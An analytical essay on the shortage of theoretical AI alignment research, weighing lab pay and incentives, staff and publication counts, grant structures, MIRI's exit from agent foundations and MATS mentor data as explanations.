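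Experiments can bear on theory too. Wentworth has proposed that different intelligent systems will tend to arrive at similar concepts because the structure of the world favours them. A supporter cited an experiment in which networks represented data in similar ways even when the data were unlike their training examples. A sceptic replied that Wentworth's mathematics could be correct and still not help anyone find and change the goals of an advanced AI.

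Another advantage of working at a lab is that researchers can apply what they learn to products that people use. An independent researcher with an equally good method has to persuade a company to adopt it. But this advantage can also influence which problems lab researchers choose, since a project that improves a product may get more support within the company. A researcher can sincerely prefer such a project because it will reach users, yet it may do little about the risk that brought her into the field.

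Hiring managers may also favour experimentalists simply because they do better research. If so, the shortage of jobs for theorists isn't a distortion. A list of recruits can't show whether this is the reason, because a manager who cares about research quality and one who cares about products might hire the same engineer. But if a candidate had done excellent safety research that the company couldn't use, the first manager would want her and the second would probably prefer someone more useful to the business.

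Researchers outside the labs also face distorting incentives. Universities reward academics for publications that look impressive, even when the work contributes little to a useful theory. On LessWrong, a provocative claim can attract more attention than a careful one. The reviewer who defended tractable problems guessed that Wentworth's post received 328 points mainly because it was so provocative.

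Richard Ngo, who mentors a theory stream at MATS, has partly blamed bad incentives and outside pressure for the field's problems. He has also praised the clarity of the early rationalist community, from which much of the field grew. A critic pointed out that members of that community once planned to build a safe superintelligence with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Labs weren't yet offering large salaries for alignment research, so theorists evidently made serious mistakes without the influence of lab money. The labs' influence may still be harmful, especially if they now employ as much of the field's talent as the Lightcone estimate suggests.

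### Kidd's case for a portfolio

Kidd thinks the field should spread its people across many approaches because nobody knows which will work. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI safety had too often put nearly everything into whichever plan looked best at the time. His interviewer mentioned a survey by the company AE Studio in which researchers seemed to think the field still lacked the ideas it needed. Kidd doubted the survey was representative but agreed that more ideas would help.

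Even so, he said it would be "strictly counterproductive" for a very strong iterator to give up experiments and look for a new paradigm. In his opinion, "the central ideas are still our actual best bets", and they need more people. His claim was about the next person to change direction, and he added that it would be bad if everyone worked on the central ideas.

The two recommendations are compatible if people have different strengths. In the invented example below, 100 researchers start on the standard approach, then ten move to the search for a new paradigm. The last column assumes that the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

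| Who moves | Standard approach succeeds | New paradigm succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Ten people suited to theory | 30% | 4% | 32.8% |
| Ten of the best experimentalists | 28% | 1% | 28.7% |

Moving the ten people suited to theory to the new paradigm helps, even though it is much less likely to succeed than the standard approach. They weren't contributing much to the experiments, and their ideas provide a second chance if the experiments fail. Moving the best experimentalists makes things worse, because the standard approach loses more than the new one gains.

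Wentworth would dispute the second column of the table. If the standard approach has only a 2% chance of producing something that works on superintelligent AI, and that chance drops to 1% when the best experimentalists leave, very little is lost by moving them. Kidd's advice therefore depends on his confidence in current research and on the general case for diversity.

Kidd wants funders to let experienced researchers follow their own judgement, and he thinks bounties, or prizes for solving particular problems, could also work. The interviewer recalled that MATS had earlier described funders as reluctant to support completely new directions. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had recently done an "amazing job" of backing novel research, including Principles of Intelligence, a programme for long-shot work on interpretability and agency. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to MATS,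 which gives Kidd a reason to praise it.

Kidd sees a place even for plans that might take people until 2063 to finish. If AI systems become good at research, they could do decades of technical work much faster, and they would have a better starting point if people had already developed the ideas. A small group of theorists could therefore be valuable even if they never finish a theory. Some would also need to be able to judge whether the AI's answer was right.

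## What research output, jobs and grants show about theoretical work

Theorists make up roughly 2% to 6% of the people in technical AI safety, depending on who counts as a theorist. Theory accounts for about 8% of the field's public output and about 3% of safety papers from the leading labs. These small shares are consistent with concerns about lab incentives, but the largest known loss of theorists came when the nonprofit MIRI gave up its theoretical programme in 2024. MIRI said it no longer expected important results in time.

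### How many theorists there are

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 67 active organisations have a total of 604 full-time-equivalent technical staff. He made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and publications.

He puts each organisation in one category. Three active groups work on agent foundations and have eight staff between them. The Alignment Research Center, which he classes separately as theoretical research, has four. Together they have 12 staff, compared with 122 in interpretability and 100 in evaluations.

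A looser definition of theory nearly triples the number. Timaeus and Simplex use mathematics to study trained networks, but McAleese classifies them as interpretability. Others, such as the interdisciplinary fellowship PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence), have their own categories.

| What counts as theory | Staff | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and the Alignment Research Center | 12 | 2.0% |
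| The same, plus Timaeus and Simplex | 22 | 3.6% |
| The same, plus two interdisciplinary groups, work on provably safe AI and work on brain-like AI | 34 | 5.6% |

Classifying researchers by organisation hides theorists who work at mostly empirical organisations. McAleese puts all 50 technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute under evaluations, although some of them work on mathematical guarantees. He also leaves out most independent researchers, including John Wentworth, who made the streetlight argument. If his list missed 20 people like Wentworth, adding them would raise the narrowest count from 12 to 32, or about 5% of a slightly larger field.

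The estimates for small groups are rough too. McAleese lists five staff in 2025 for Dovetail, an agent foundations group. Dovetail itself reported two for 2024 in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*. But he may have missed empirical researchers as well. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his estimate of 30, and another suspected that the whole field was 50% to 100% larger than his total.

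### How much they publish

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts a year of papers and blog posts, up to the end of November 2025, by research agenda. Adding up its entries, apart from separate lists for each lab, gives this picture:

| Type of work | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Studying and changing models' behaviour from outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
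| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs or of AIs and people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3% |
| AI designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The theory group includes agent foundations, proofs about what safety methods can guarantee, and research on AI systems that accept correction. Another 12 outputs, on the game theory of multiple AIs, are in the fifth row. Counting those as theory would bring the theory group's share to 10%. Some outputs appear under more than one agenda, so all shares are approximate.

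Theory does better here than in the staff count partly because the review includes posts on the Alignment Forum, where many theorists publish. A two-page argument counts the same as a paper that took ten engineers six months. But the reviewers admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", so they probably missed unfinished theory.

Nobody seems to have counted contrarian work separately, but the review's data label agendas by how difficult they assume alignment will be. About 175 outputs, or 23%, belong to agendas designed for the worst case. Most of these are outside the theory group, including work on AI control and reverse-engineering networks. Pessimism about alignment is therefore much more common than theoretical work, though the labels describe whole agendas, not what each researcher believes.

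Theory makes up a larger share of what MATS offers than of jobs in the field. At most 15% of the streams in its winter 2027 round are open to theorists, and most of those are also in the empirical track. Theory's share is therefore unlikely to fall most at MATS, unless mentors in the mixed streams mainly choose experimentalists.

### Safety papers from the labs

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

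| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave, for study | 1 |
| Safety of several AIs together | 0 |
| AI control | 0 |

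Agent foundations falls under "safety by design", together with formal proofs of safety and AI modelled on the human brain. Other rows also include some theory, such as mathematical work on whether training could preserve a tendency to seek power. If all three papers in the power-seeking row were theoretical, the total would be five out of 80, or 6%.

Labs may not publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what labs gain from each area. Safety by design scored poorly because it gets little public attention, regulators can't easily demand it, and it is unlikely to make current products more useful. By contrast, training on human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more helpful. This is the best available evidence that labs have commercial reasons to prefer some kinds of alignment research, but it doesn't show why any particular researcher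 chose a topic.

Labs have worked in some of these areas despite weak incentives. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies' incentives to study deliberately misbehaving models to grow little, and had found one paper on the subject. By the end of 2025, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* listed 17 outputs on one branch of this research, which studies how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave generally. It listed another 22 on AI control. Lab researchers contributed to both. Staff can evidently get a lab to support work with little commercial value, but both areas are experimental, and there is no visible comparable rise in theoretical work.

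More recent counts of lab research don't separate theory from other work. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 378 publications from the same three labs into safety, capabilities and other work. Anthropic's safety share appeared to fall over time, while OpenAI's appeared to rise. A reader pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could explain much of the fall.

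*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers five companies and six US universities, and identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. It found that companies were focusing more on alignment and on testing before release, and less on problems that arise once people use a product, such as bias. This kind of narrowing favours alignment as a whole.

### Whether companies narrow AI research

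Larger datasets exist for AI research in general. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million scientific preprints. An algorithm grouped words that tended to occur together into topics, and the researchers used 557 of these topics to measure how varied AI research was.

One of their measures, the Rao–Stirling index, depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics and how different the topics are. To calculate it, take each pair of topics, multiply their two shares by the distance between them, and add up the results:

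D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Suppose a field has only two topics, theory and experiments, separated by a distance of 0.8. If each has half the papers, the diversity index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If experiments have 90% of the papers, the index is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, which is 64% lower. This drop could happen even if theorists published as much as before and experimentalists published far more.

On this index and a similar one, AI research became much more varied after 2012, but its variety stopped growing around 2017. Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and found that the company papers were less varied on all nine versions of the measures. Companies specialised in deep learning, advertising and recommendation systems, and did relatively little research on health, ethics or older approaches to AI.

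The result is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations over three years, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies' research was less diverse in 15 of 18 regressions, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance in only five. Three of those five gave each organisation its own baseline, which can't properly isolate the effect of being a company because no organisation in the data switches between being a company and a university.

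The organisations with the narrowest research included universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as Google and Microsoft. Prestige or competition for fashionable results may therefore narrow research even where nobody is selling a product. Many MATS applicants come from universities, and some may have learned to prefer popular topics there.

The data end in August 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and hardly any of the papers concern alignment. The data also compare organisations, not the same researchers before and after a change of job. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* is better evidence on the effect of changing jobs, because it followed people who moved to companies. The two studies make it plausible that a growing lab presence would narrow alignment research, but they can't show how much of the shortage of theory comes from labs.

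### What longer grants do to research

Biomedical science offers better evidence that funding terms affect what people study. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded under two American systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports individual scientists for five years at a time, lets them change projects and is forgiving at the first renewal. The National Institutes of Health usually gives shorter grants for specified projects and is less tolerant of failure.

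The economists compared 73 Howard Hughes scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the Howard Hughes group. After their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists wrote nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. They also wrote more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. The keywords of their papers changed more, which suggests they had moved into new subjects.

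Alignment funding gives researchers little time to show results, even if they get a MATS extension. Suppose a theory takes three years to produce anything a funder can assess, and a researcher without results has a 50% chance of renewal each year. She needs two renewals, so she has a 25% chance of being funded for all three years. With a five-year grant, she wouldn't need a renewal before she had results.

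But the people in the study already had laboratories and strong records. Their appointments also brought them money and prestige, and the economists couldn't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of the funder's patience. A five-year grant to someone who has just finished a 12-week fellowship would be much riskier. The study supports long grants for proven theorists more strongly than for newcomers.

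Novel research also takes longer to win recognition. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined scientific articles from 2001 and called a paper novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 11% qualified. The most novel papers were more likely than others to become highly cited over 15 years, but not over the first three years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

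A funder who judges alignment fellows after 18 months could make the same mistake. However, the measure is hard to apply to alignment theory because much of it appears in blog posts that cite no journals. Theory also isn't always novel. The first experiment on a new kind of deception may be more original than another paper on an established question in decision theory.

In a 2020 study, the economist Kyle Myers looked at how biomedical researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular subjects. It took a lot of expected funding to get them to move even to a slightly different topic, because they would have lost some of the value of their equipment, reputation and expertise. If alignment is similar, lab pay will rarely turn an experienced theorist into an experimentalist. Newcomers have less to lose, so they are more likely to consider pay when choosing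 a topic.

### Jobs and grants for theorists

Theorists looking for a salaried job have few specialist employers to choose from. The table gives McAleese's staff estimates for 2025, which include some people who do experiments or run programmes.

| Organisation | Main subject | Founded | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Mathematical theory of learning agents | 2017 | 2 |
| Alignment Research Center | Formal explanations of what networks do | 2021 | 4 |
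| Dovetail | Agent foundations | 2022 | 5 |
| Principles of Intelligence | Ideas from other sciences | 2022 | 5 |
| Timaeus | How networks change during training | 2023 | 8 |
| Orthogonal | Agent foundations | 2023 | 1 |
| Simplex | How networks represent the world | 2024 | 2 |
| LawZero | Powerful AI that has no goals of its own | 2025 | 10 |

Seven of the eight started in 2021 or later, so new theory groups have kept finding money while lab pay was high. The groups are small except for LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded and launched with about $30 million in donations. LawZero is also the clearest case of well-funded contrarian work, because Bengio thinks companies should stop trying to build AI agents, which the labs are selling, and instead develop systems that only explain and predict.

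*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts ten technical staff at MIRI until 2024, almost as many people as the narrowest count of theorists now includes. MIRI has since turned to public advocacy and policy, and argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The change reduced theoretical work but did not make MIRI less contrarian, since it still opposes the labs' plans.

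Grants support much more theoretical work than the staff table shows. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to produce AI systems with mathematical proofs that their risk is below a set limit. McAleese lists ARIA as one person because its money pays researchers at other organisations.

The Alignment Project's first round also included theoretical subjects, such as computational complexity and game theory. Its grants averaged at most about £450,000, enough to pay one theorist for several years or a small team for one year. People who missed that round may have to wait a long time for another.

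ARIA and the Alignment Project have together committed about £86 million. Much of it pays for software and experiments, but a tenth of it would pay 12 theorists £100,000 a year each for about seven years. Government money on this scale can sustain a field that companies ignore. But it favours mathematicians who can describe a project in advance, and a philosopher with an unfinished idea may still depend on private donors.

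A few theorists have lasting support from private donors. The Astera Institute, a private foundation, funds Steven Byrnes to study how the brain produces social instincts and what that implies for AI. CORAL's mathematical research programme has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. A programme with four funders is less exposed if one of them changes its mind.

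### Growth in experiments and the loss of MIRI

Theory's share could have fallen simply because language models attracted so many experimentalists. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, outsiders had few capable general-purpose models to test. According to a study cited in a discussion of McAleese's earlier survey, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, alignment preprints and forum posts rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts grew faster than preprints.

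McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025. His model assumes each organisation has been its present size since its founding, so it can't show how many theorists there were in 2022. A rough calculation can still compare the effect of growth with the loss of MIRI, assuming there were 22 theorists in 2022, ten of them at MIRI.

- In 2022 they would have been 22 out of 300, or 7.3%.
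- If nobody had left by 2025, they would have been 22 out of 614, or 3.6%.
- Without MIRI's ten, they would have been 12 out of 604, or 2.0%.

In this example, the share falls by 5.3 percentage points. About 70% of that fall comes from growth elsewhere, and the rest comes from MIRI's decision. The whole decline could happen without anyone leaving theory for a lab job. Pay could still have contributed to the growth by attracting people who would otherwise have become theorists or never joined the field.

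### Results, changes of mind and mentors

MIRI's own explanation is the clearest evidence that theory's lack of results mattered. Delaney and colleagues report that MIRI had grown "increasingly pessimistic" that agent foundations would yield significant results soon enough. At the end of 2020, MIRI had already said that another set of research projects, begun in 2017, had largely failed. MIRI had produced admired mathematics, including a method for assigning probabilities to unproven statements, but no technique that made a working AI system safe.

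This doesn't prove that theory is less promising than experiments. MIRI also thinks that most experimental work will fail, and it turned to advocacy because it expected dangerous AI to arrive before either approach could succeed. It expected this partly because the labs were advancing so quickly. The labs may therefore have reduced theoretical work by shortening the time available for it, even without hiring any theorists.

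Several well-known theorists have also changed jobs or methods, apparently for different reasons. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, left in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, a move he certainly didn't make for the pay. Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI before he co-founded Redwood Research and began working on AI control. Evan Hubinger did influential theoretical work at MIRI and later joined Anthropic, where he has led experiments on deceptive models. Richard Ngo moved the other way, from OpenAI to independent theoretical research.

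Of these four careers, only Hubinger's fits the story of a theorist who becomes an experimentalist at a lab. His earlier theory was about deceptive AI, so he may have wanted to test it once he had suitable models. Public career histories can't show how much money influenced such moves. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who also worked at MIRI, were still doing agent foundations research in 2025, so MIRI's withdrawal from that work didn't end the careers of all its theorists.

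A shortage of mentors probably limits the number of new theorists, and MATS selection data for summer 2026 provide some evidence of this. Mentors put 33% of the theory applicants they reviewed on at least one stream's list of preferred candidates, compared with 23% of the empirical applicants. But only 48% of the listed theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% of the listed empirical applicants.

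The theory streams likely found more good people than they could take, though the overlap between the tracks makes this uncertain. If they did, MATS could get more theorists by recruiting a few more mentors, without persuading anyone to turn down a lab salary. But past lab salaries may have reduced the supply of mentors by drawing away people who would now be senior theorists.

### Whether the dates match

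If higher lab pay caused the move away from theory, pay should have risen before the move began. The dates below cover the events already described and a few well-documented ones involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Year | Alignment research | Pay and company value |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | | Pay at the top of the AI industry begins to rise sharply |
| 2016 | | OpenAI, then a nonprofit, pays its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million |
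| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, and MIRI reports that its recent projects have largely failed | |
| 2022 | Alignment output passes 400 papers and posts a year | |
| 2023 | | Investors value Anthropic at about $4 billion |
| 2024 | MIRI gives up agent foundations | |
| 2025 | The narrowest count finds 12 theorists among 604 staff | Investors value Anthropic at $183 billion |

The enormous gains in Anthropic's shares came after MIRI first reported disappointing results, and too late to have started the growth in experimental alignment research, which was well under way by 2022. They could still have affected who stayed in theory after 2023 and what newcomers chose to study.

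High salaries are harder to rule out as a cause because they came before the growth in experiments. If they were enough to draw people out of theory, the move should have started well before GPT-3, but the available counts are too poor to show whether it did. The release of usable language models fits the timing of the growth in experiments better, although those models also made the labs richer and let them hire more people.

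A better test would be to list everyone who was publishing alignment theory in 2020 and record what they worked on, and for whom, in each later year. The group was small enough to interview. If theorists with lab offers gave up theory much more often than colleagues who moved to nonprofits or stayed independent, the labs would look responsible. If both groups gave it up at the same rate, disappointment with the research would be a better explanation. The interviewer could also ask each person whether their doubts came before the job offer.
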